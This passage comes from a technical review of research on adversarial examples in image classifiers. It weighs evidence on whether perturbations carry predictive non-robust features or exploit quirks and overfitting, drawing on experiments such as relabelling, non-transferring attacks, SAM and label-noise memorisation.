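When the perturbations came from a robust network, the second network mostly learned to give the visible content the wrong names, calling cats "deer". When they came from an ordinary network, it gave the correct class far more often than the shifted one. In that case, much of what it learned came from the perturbations, even though it could have fitted every training label using the visible content alone.

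But that preference depends on the set-up. Nakkiran repeated the shifted experiment with a ResNet-18, ten steps of PGD and an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The second network gave the correct class for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%. It had learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, though 23.7% is well above chance and the 5.8% in the control with a robust network.

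The shifted labels also help address a gap in the formal definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that a feature can satisfy the definition by combining a robust pattern that predicts the label with a fragile one that predicts nothing. If all non-robust features were like this, the attack would reverse only the fragile pattern. The second network would then learn to associate the robust pattern with the wrong label and fail on real images. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it did not fail, so at least some fragile patterns must predict the label on their own.

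It is less certain whether people could recognise those patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain features that people can identify, and that these features explain why the second network succeeds. If so, the signal would mean something to humans, but it would still predict labels on new images and so would still be evidence against random overfitting.

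### Does the second network merely copy the first?

The second network never trained on a correctly labelled image of a deer, but the perturbations were made using the first network, which did. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the experiment is an indirect form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

Wallace showed that a network can learn to predict real labels from another network's mistakes, even without perturbations. After two passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, a ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace ran it on the training images, kept the 18,768 that it misclassified, and labelled each with the network's wrong prediction. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

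A network can even learn a task from images unrelated to it. Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly.

A third example comes closest to random overfitting. Wallace placed 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to fit all 32. A second network, trained only on wrongly labelled adversarial versions of these points, still gave 23 of the original points their original labels, when guessing would get about 16 right. Adversarial examples can therefore pass on random labels that the first network memorised. But this test used the points that the first network had learned from, whereas the test images in the relabelling experiment were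 new to both networks. Neither of Wallace's networks could have predicted random labels for new points.

Engstrom and colleagues largely accept the description but dispute what follows from it. They argue that the second network cannot be copying the first network's parameters, because the experiments also work when the two have different architectures. Their own hypothesis is that it copies the first network's use of certain features. If those features did not predict labels on new images, a copy of the first network would fail on those images too. They explain Wallace's results in the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake would learn to connect green with frogs, which would help it recognise real frogs.

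A large set of examples labelled with the first network's answers is not always enough for a second network to reproduce the first one's function. Nakkiran designed perturbations that fooled the first network but did not transfer. A second network trained on the perturbed examples learned almost nothing about the correct labels, although the first network agreed with nearly every label in the set.

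The two kinds of experiment also differ in where the labels came from. In Wallace's tests with unaltered images, the labels came from the first network, so they contained information about it. In the relabelling experiment, the labels were set at random or by a fixed rule before the attack began, so only the perturbations could carry information about the first network to the second. Wallace is right that learning from mistakes does not generally require perturbations, but in this dataset the second network could only have learned to recognise real deer from the perturbations.

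The objection does make the experiment less direct evidence of what the data contains. The experiment shows which patterns the first network used, and that these patterns help predict the labels of new images. A different kind of first network might use other patterns.

### Why learning from perturbations works

Two theoretical papers explain how one network's perturbations can teach another. In Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, the setting is a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another when treated as lists of numbers. Under these conditions the trained network has a simple decision boundary, and the best perturbation of size ε towards a target label t is

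η = ε · t · S / ‖S‖, where S = Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ.

Here xₖ is a training image, yₖ is its correct label and λₖ is a positive weight. S adds the weighted training images of one class and subtracts those of the other. A perturbation that looks like noise is therefore a blend of the whole training set, in which each image's correct label determines whether it is added or subtracted.

The second network's decision about a new image z then depends on the sum of two terms:

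(effect of the mislabelled images) + ε · F(z) / ‖S‖.

The sign of F gives the first network's answer, so the second term always favours that answer. With random labels, the mislabelled images push the second network towards different answers, and their effects mostly cancel out. For a test image that is slightly similar to all N training images, the first term shrinks roughly as 1/N and the second only as 1/√N. With enough images, the perturbations dominate and the second network agrees with the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images but have little in common with the rest.

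The theory is weaker for the harder version of the experiment. With two classes, shifting the labels means flipping every one, so the mislabelled images no longer cancel out. To explain success in this case, Kumano and colleagues also assume that ordinary networks focus on non-robust features. Earlier experiments support this assumption, but it is close to the claim at issue.

They also consider perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs, and prove under milder conditions that the second network can still classify real images. Using noise removes another way the network could learn from the image rather than the perturbation, since a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" might happen to have a horse in the background.

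The requirement of near right angles is severe. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 images could satisfy the condition, but the training set has 50,000. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the requirement and allows any distribution of data, but assumes a very wide network, whose parameters hardly change during training. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder of limited size. The two networks provably agree, with high probability, on any input for which simplified versions of both give the same answer by a large enough margin.

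Neither analysis covers the deep networks used in the original experiment. Both concern whether the two networks agree, not whether the first network is right. In this respect they fit Wallace's account, in which the second network imitates the first. The second network can then be accurate on new images only if the first network is, and that depends on the data.

### Removing the fragile patterns from the data

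If predictive but fragile patterns make networks vulnerable, then ordinary training on data without them should produce more robust networks. Nobody has a list of these patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

For each training image x, the researchers took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the activations in the robust network's last hidden layer were almost the same as for x. They gave the new image x's label. The new image keeps the patterns the robust network uses to recognise x, while its other patterns come mostly from the starting image and are unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

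| Training method and data | Unaltered images | Under attack, L2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

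The training method was the same in the first three rows, so the rise from under 5% to 48.20% must come from the data. This is evidence against explanations based only on the architecture or the training procedure. The control shows that the filtering process does not by itself make networks robust.

But the filtered dataset recovers only part of the robustness that adversarial training provides, and the shortfall grows with the size of the attack. At an L-infinity limit of 8, Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 2.0% with the filtered data and 61.6% with adversarial training. They argue that networks find new non-robust features in the filtered images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the difference between filtered and ordinary images. In one comparison with an L2 limit of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49%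 on filtered test images and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

### Learning from perturbations and transfer

The feature account also offers a reason for transfer: a perturbation that reverses a predictive pattern should fool every network that uses it.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted dataset made with a ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on real test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the shifted dataset were also fooled more often. The same pattern appeared with targeted attacks.

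The trend rests on only five architectures, and similarity between architectures could also produce it. A network built much like a ResNet-50 might respond similarly to perturbations made for a ResNet-50, which would make it both better at learning from them and easier to fool with them. Nakkiran's perturbations provide a better test because the attack changes while the architecture stays the same. They hardly transferred, and the second network learned almost nothing about real labels from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that this result fits the trend line from the five architectures.

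### How far the result extends

The experiments show that PGD perturbations made against ordinary image classifiers can contain patterns that predict the correct labels of new images. Engstrom and colleagues say they do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, or that the dataset is the only cause. A perturbation could combine a predictive pattern with quirks of one network, and the second network would still learn from the predictive part. The 43.7% accuracy therefore does not measure the share of adversarial examples that use predictive patterns.

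The result may also be weaker in other tasks. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, repeated the random version with detectors that separate drones from everything else. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5 on a 0–1 scale, the second networks did no better than chance on the original test images. They improved as the limit shrank, but generally remained far below detectors trained on the original data. This is only modest evidence against the feature account, because a change of half the brightness range is easy to see and the detectors used image features learned on ImageNet and then frozen. Any weakness in those features may not have come from learning to detect drones.

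CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, so the experiment can only show that a pattern predicts labels within that source. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose images differ somewhat from the originals. The patterns still predicted labels there. The network trained on the random version scored 55%, down from 63.3%, and the network trained on the shifted version scored 44%, about the same as before.

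A pattern that predicts labels in the test set may not predict them in images collected differently. Suppose the camera used for a dataset's ship photographs gave them a blue tint. An attack towards "ship" would add some of that tint, and a second network trained on the attacked images could learn to use it to recognise the ships in the test set. The network would pass the relabelling experiment but could still fail on photographs of ships taken with other cameras.

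## Are some adversarial examples quirks of a single model?

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations from an ordinary attack can contain patterns that predict real labels. An attack could also succeed without such patterns by exploiting a quirk of the one network it targets. This raises the questions of whether such examples exist and how often ordinary attacks produce them.

### An attack designed not to transfer

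Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so following the gradient towards "plane" will probably make the picture bluer. Other networks also associate blue with planes, so the change may fool them too. To avoid such shared patterns, Nakkiran added a second requirement to the attack: the target network must give the wrong answer while other networks trained for the same task still give the right one. The attack minimises

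loss(f(x′), t) + average over i of loss(fᵢ(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the target network, the fᵢ are the other networks, t is the chosen wrong class and y is the correct class. A blue tint would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search favours changes that affect f alone.

The target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the others were ten more ResNet-18s trained from different random starts. Nakkiran then tried the examples on another ResNet-18 that the attack had not used, and counted a transfer only when this model predicted the chosen wrong class.

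| Attack | Success on the target network | Transfer to a fresh network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Non-transferring attack, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Non-transferring attack, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The result on the fresh network matters most because the attack had no access to that network, whereas it had access to the ten it was designed not to fool. The examples did not fool the fresh network either, so they exploit something particular to f. Such weaknesses are common, since the attack found one for nearly every image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to ImageNet and to pairs of different architectures, though the effect was weaker when the attack used a stand-in for the network it was meant not to fool.

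Nakkiran next used these examples in the relabelling experiment with shifted labels.

| Perturbations in the training set | New network gives the correct class | New network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the non-transferring perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels and almost nothing else. This is expected if the perturbations contain no pattern that predicts the target class. But the second term of the attack may also have contributed, because it pushes the other networks' predictions towards the original class. In an image of a cat labelled "deer", it could strengthen the patterns typical of cats and so train the new network to associate them with deer.

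Random labels largely avoid this problem, because the original class then barely helps to predict the label. Crawford and colleagues also tried random labels, and their new network reached 11.3% accuracy on real test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. This low accuracy is better evidence that the perturbations contained little that a network could use on real images.

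Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. In their reply, published as Engstrom and colleagues, the same researchers argue that fixing these "bugs" would still leave networks vulnerable through non-robust features. They also see Nakkiran's result as further evidence that transfer is linked to predictive patterns. Nakkiran agrees that standard PGD finds features, so the two sides disagree little about the facts.

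### How the mixture changes with perturbation size

To estimate how often ordinary attacks exploit quirks, Crawford and colleagues used their comparison with four retrained copies of the target network, which gives each successful adversarial example a score:

score = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / average of JS( F(u), F(v) ).

F is the average output of the four copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two lists of class probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The denominator averages over ordinary images u from the original class and v from the class the attack produced. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output about as much as replacing the cat with a real deer would, while a score near 0 means their output barely changed.

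A low score is a stricter condition than failure to transfer. Suppose the copies are 99% confident that an image is a cat rather than a deer, and equally confident that typical deer images are deer. A score of 0.05 then means that their confidence in "cat" falls to about 97.5%. If it fell to 60%, the copies would still give the right answer, so the example would fail to transfer, but the score would be about 0.47.

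The main test used PGD with 100 steps to attack a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The model classified 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of low scores by the fall in accuracy that the attack caused.

| L-infinity limit | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | The same, as a share of all test images |
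|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | about 14% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | about 29% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | about 10% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | about 0.1% |

Between 1/255 and 3/255, the share of low-scoring examples fell but their number roughly doubled, because the attack succeeded on many more images. The number fell only above 3/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a quirk often takes a smaller change than reversing a predictive pattern, and that gradient-based attacks tend to reverse predictive patterns once the limit is large enough. They found a similar decline on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

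Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the network. When Crawford and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, 26.1% of successful examples scored below 0.05 at 8/255, and the share fell to 2.3% only at 32/255. Reversing the patterns this network uses also took a change about four times as large.

Quirks are not necessarily rare at 8/255, despite the ordinary network's score of 0.1%. Nakkiran used the same limit on CIFAR-10 and found a non-transferring example for nearly every image. Ordinary PGD at that size almost always changes predictive patterns, and the score does not measure whether a quirk also helped.

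At the smallest perturbation sizes, low transfer scores may overstate the role of quirks. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools a network. The resulting examples hardly transferred, even to a version of the same network saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data. That late in training, the two versions probably use much the same patterns, so the examples more likely failed because they had only just crossed the final version's decision boundary. PGD does not stop at the boundary, but a limit of 1/255 leaves it little room to go further.

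### Is the argument circular?

Crawford and colleagues assume that networks retrained from different random starts learn the same predictive patterns, so they score an example as a quirk if the retrained networks barely react to it. It would therefore be circular to use those scores to conclude that non-transferring examples contain no predictive patterns.

The assumption could fail in either direction. One network may learn a pattern that predicts labels but that its four copies hardly use, and the pattern would then count as a quirk under this score. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) gives some reason to expect this, since it reports that no ordinary network had features that overlapped substantially with those of all the others.

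Conversely, a weakness that every ResNet-50 has because of its architecture would count as a feature of the data. Architecture does seem to matter. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that fooling most of a pool of MNIST classifiers took more distinct attacks when the pool mixed architectures and training methods than when its members differed only in their random starts. The difference was clearest at a small perturbation size.

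The link between transfer and predictive patterns therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on defining those patterns by transfer, and the relabelling test provides some. Training on ordinary PGD examples with shifted labels gave 33.4% accuracy on real images, compared with 7.8% for non-transferring examples. Ordinary PGD examples also gave higher accuracy when the labels were random.

A second test uses data augmentation. Crawford and colleagues had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images while training their networks. This encourages a network to use patterns that survive such changes, so an adversarial example that relies on those patterns should survive the changes too.

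| Examples after random augmentation | Still classified as the target class | Classified correctly again |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The contrast is large, and the test used only the attacked network, so the result did not depend on other networks' outputs. Together, the two tests are good evidence that examples designed not to transfer work differently from typical PGD examples.

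These tests are weaker evidence for the percentages at each perturbation size. Both used non-transferring examples made with Nakkiran's method, and the augmentation test allowed changes of up to 16/255. Neither used the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD produced at 1/255. The 51.4% figure estimates the share of quirks only if those low-scoring examples behave like the ones made with Nakkiran's method. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that even the examples from Nakkiran's method may contain some predictive patterns. Applying the augmentations to the low-scoring PGD examples would test this directly.

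### Training that removes quirks

If a slight rotation or crop undoes an adversarial example, the region of error around it is probably narrow. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around several examples and found a sharp dip around the low-scoring ones, while the loss around the high-scoring ones curved about as gently as it did around ordinary images.

This suggested a connection with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that researchers developed to improve ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each image. SAM leaves the images alone and looks for the worst small change v to the network's parameters θ:

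min over θ of E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of loss(θ + v, x, y) ].

A network trained this way keeps a low loss when its parameters shift slightly. Crawford and colleagues compared such a network with the ordinary one on CIFAR-10.

| L-infinity limit | Accuracy under attack: ordinary | Accuracy under attack: SAM | Scores below 0.05: ordinary | Scores below 0.05: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 51.4% | 9.2% |
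| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

If the SAM network was also about 94% accurate on unaltered images, the figures at 1/255 fit the quirk explanation closely. Examples scoring above 0.05 fooled the ordinary network on about 13% of test images and the SAM network on about 14%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from low-scoring examples, which fell from about 14% of images to about 1%.

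At 3/255, the SAM network misclassified almost as many images as the ordinary one, but 92% of the successful attacks now scored above 0.05. Removing quirks gave little protection once the attacker could also reverse the predictive patterns, which supports Engstrom and colleagues' point that fixing bugs is not enough.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue instead that the benefit comes from SAM leading networks to rely more on robust features. They prove that SAM increases this reliance in a linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak, non-robust ones. In one comparison, SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% and ordinary accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%.

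If that were also the main effect in deep networks, an attacker should need a larger change to reverse the patterns a SAM network uses. Crawford and colleagues estimated the size of this change by following the gradient of the retrained copies until the change fooled the target network. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size was 0.38 for both the ordinary and SAM networks, and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. On SVHN, the SAM network needed a slightly smaller change than the ordinary one. These measurements favour the quirk explanation in deep networks, where the linear proof does not directly apply, but they again rely on agreement between retrained copies to identify features.

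Work on improving attacks separately supports the link between sharpness and transfer. *Going Further* (2023) replaced an ordinary source network with one trained to have low sharpness, which improved the transfer success of nine other attack techniques by 0.4 to 35.5 percentage points. If a less sharp network has fewer quirks, an attack on it is more likely to use patterns that other networks share.

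### The same wrong class or a different one

An adversarial example that fools two networks can make them predict the same wrong class or different ones. Waseda and colleagues counted these two outcomes separately, using only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack. In one test, they altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to try to make a ResNet-18 assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then tested the altered images on a VGG-16, which has a different architecture. They repeated the test with an attack designed to fool both the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121.

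| Networks used to design the attack | ResNet-18 not fooled | Only ResNet-18 fooled | Both fooled, different classes | Both fooled, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

In the first row, the VGG-16 gave the same wrong class in 63% of the cases where the attack fooled both networks. If the VGG-16's errors were unrelated to the target class, they would match it in about 11% of cases. The attacker chose the target classes at random, so any general preference the VGG-16 has for certain classes can explain little of the agreement. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that the perturbations contained something specific to the target class that both networks use.

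The second row fits the same explanation. Perturbations that have to fool two networks must rely more on patterns the networks share. They fooled the ResNet-18 less often, but when they did, they were more likely to fool the VGG-16 too, and the two networks then agreed in 80% of cases.

These datasets have only a few classes. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that examples rarely transfer to a chosen class on ImageNet. But Waseda and colleagues also found that untargeted attacks often led models to the same wrong class on a dataset of 100 aircraft types, where chance agreement would be about 1%.

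Different wrong answers are harder to interpret. They occurred even between networks with the same architecture and initial parameters, and larger perturbations did not make them less common. Quirks of the individual networks could be responsible, but a perturbation might also weaken a shared pattern for the correct class, so that each network predicts the class it scores next highest.

Another possibility, which Waseda and colleagues propose, is that one perturbation contains patterns of two wrong classes, which the networks weigh differently. To test this, they designed perturbations to make one network classify an image as class 1 and another classify the same image as class 2. On CIFAR-10, this worked for over 90% of images. They then relabelled the altered images, once with class 1 and once with class 2, and trained new networks on each version. The table gives accuracy on real test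 images when the attacked pair was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16.

| Labels in the training set | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, the target for the attacked ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Class 2, the target for the attacked VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

The new VGG-16 learned from both sets of labels, so the same perturbations contained predictive patterns of two classes. Different wrong answers can therefore arise from predictive patterns, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary attacks. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms also contribute.

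After training on the same dataset, the new VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy, but the new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, no better than guessing. One network's failure to learn in a relabelling test therefore does not prove that the perturbations contain nothing predictive. The failure may have come from an unlucky training run or poor settings. The low accuracies that Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues obtained from non-transferring examples would be stronger evidence if networks of several other architectures had also failed to learn from them.

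## Can fitting noise in the training data make a model easier to fool?

Random overfitting could explain why a particular model is easy to fool, even though it is a poor explanation for errors that separately trained models share. Researchers have worked out several cases in which a model fits the noise in its training data and stays accurate on new images, but becomes far more sensitive to small changes in them.

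### Boundaries that tilt

Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for instance, are almost always black. The weight a classifier gives such a pixel barely affects its answers on ordinary digits, but an attacker can change the pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) bases an explanation of adversarial examples on this difference.

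Suppose a program takes two measurements from each image, both normally distributed. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it contains no information about the class. A linear classifier answers according to the sign of

(first measurement) + t · (second measurement).

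When t is 0, the classifier ignores the second measurement. Raising t tilts the boundary.

| Weight t | Tilt of the boundary | Error on new images | Distance from the class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.04% | 1 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.04% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.08% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 89.9° | 17% | 0.001 |

With a weight of 100, the classifier is still right more than 99.9% of the time, but an attacker needs a change only a hundredth as large as before. Nearly all of that change goes into the second measurement, where a change of 0.01 is ten standard deviations. So the altered image is very close to the original but unlike anything in the data. An ordinary test set would therefore not reveal the problem. The tilt lowers accuracy only when the weight is large enough to magnify the natural variation, as in the last row.

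Unlike a non-robust feature, the second measurement predicts nothing, so a network trained on perturbations along it would learn nothing about real images.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of the boundary to overfitting. A classifier can use directions in which the images vary little to separate training images that it would otherwise get wrong. This takes very large weights, because the images differ so little in those directions. Regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, should therefore prevent the tilt.

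They tested this with images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples, because an attacker had to turn the right half grey to reach its boundary. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so the lowest possible error rate was 2.5%. With regularisation, the classifier's weights pointed within 3° of the ideal direction. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, but its weights pointed 87° away from the ideal direction and barely visible changes fooled it.

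The same thing happened when they trained classifiers to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. As they weakened the penalty through seven settings, the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages rose from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at a middle setting. With the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the perturbations came to resemble random noise, much as they do when they fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that overfitting causes a non-linear kind of tilting in deep networks, and that suitable regularisation might cure it.

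Their own results also suggest that tilting would be hard to prevent. After rescaling every pixel to vary equally and choosing the penalty that gave the best accuracy, they got a test error of only 1.2% but a tilt angle of 86°. The classifier was at its most accurate, so this tilt was not overfitting in the textbook sense. Penalising large weights did not prevent it because the weights no longer applied to raw pixel values. Most weights in a deep network apply to the outputs of earlier layers, so Goodfellow's report that such penalties failed in deep networks is only weak evidence against the tilting explanation.

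*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) provides some indirect support for tilting in deep networks. Kim, Seo and Jeon used a generative model to estimate how far altered images lie from the range of natural images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, adversarial examples for ordinary networks lay further from that range than those for adversarially trained networks. A tilted boundary would have this effect, but we can't tell from this measurement whether overfitting caused the tilt.

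### Black and white squares

Nakkiran built a task in which fitting noise makes a deep network easy to fool. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is all black or all white, apart from random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that only checks whether the image is bright or dark withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel.

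Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reached 99.9% training accuracy. About 1,000 of the labels were wrong, so the network must have memorised nearly all of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data instead of twenty produced a robust network.

The task needs both label noise and pixel noise. If all the white images were identical, no network could label only some of them "black". The pixel noise makes each image slightly different, and the network can use those differences to memorise the wrong labels. To do so, its output has to change steeply over very short distances, which an attacker can exploit.

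Only brightness predicts the label in this task, and small changes to the input cannot reverse it. The model's fragility must therefore come from fitting noise, not from using a predictive but fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the example shows overfitting can cause adversarial examples.

### Memorised labels

Fitting wrong labels makes any classifier vulnerable if the data are dense enough, as Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove. Suppose that K small regions of radius ρ together contain a share c of all images. Each region has a single true class and contains a new image with probability at least p. If each training label is wrong with probability η, and the number m of training images satisfies

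m ≥ (1 / (η·p)) · ln(K / δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial example within 2ρ of at least a share c of images.

This follows because, with that many images, each region probably contains at least one with a wrong label. The classifier has fitted that label, and every other image in the region is within 2ρ of the mislabelled image, so an attacker can change any of them into it.

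Nakkiran's task has two regions, black and white, each with a radius of 0.1 and a probability of one half. For 99% confidence, the formula requires 20 · ln(200), or about 106 training images. Every classifier that fits them all is then vulnerable on every image to a change of 0.2 per pixel. The ResNet-18 was vulnerable to a change one-twentieth of that size. Memorising wrong labels therefore guarantees some fragility, but the way the network memorised them made it much more fragile. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem and shows that the built-in biases of a type of model can greatly increase the vulnerability.

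Sanyal and colleagues made a dataset by adding random noise to copies of one MNIST "0" and one "1" and flipping some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. When the noise was strong, it fitted every label, and over a range of flip rates its ordinary test error stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theorem predicts.

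In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels and still does well on new data. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that when this happens in linear models with more parameters than training examples, the standard solution is always vulnerable to adversarial attacks, even if the true function is robust.

Adversarial training seems to discourage memorisation, but only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted all of the training labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were among the randomised labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 randomised labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still memorised roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

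Sanyal and colleagues found several mislabelled images in ordinary datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but conclude that removing such labels would not be enough to make networks robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* reports that naturally occurring label errors harm robustness less than the uniformly random errors in these experiments.

### Robust learning needs more examples

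Overfitting can leave a model fragile even when every label is correct. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a simple model of data in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1, and an image is

x = y·θ + noise,

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, proportional to d^(1/4). They prove three results:

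- One training image is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error, provided σ is not too large.
- For perturbations of up to ε per coordinate, with ε at most 1/4, a number of images proportional to ε²√d is enough for at most 1% error under attack.
- With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d images, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost 50%.

Robust learning can thus need about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, whatever the method.

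A simple classifier shows where the factor comes from. Its weights are the average of the n training images, each multiplied by its label. This average equals θ plus leftover noise of about σ/√n per coordinate. On a new image of class +1, the score is about d, and the leftover noise mostly cancels out because it is unrelated to the image. But an attacker can choose the sign of the change in every coordinate so that the effects of the noise add up, which shifts the score by roughly ε·d·σ/√n. This shift is smaller than d only when n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. The weakness is due to overfitting to the sample, and it hardly reduces ordinary accuracy.

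How much extra training data robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. For images made of purely black and white pixels, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a classifier can avoid needing more by first rounding each pixel to black or white. Adding a similar step to networks made robust learning much easier on MNIST but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%.

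*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that this gap widens during training. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off. In adversarial training, robust test error falls until shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling.

| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
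|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

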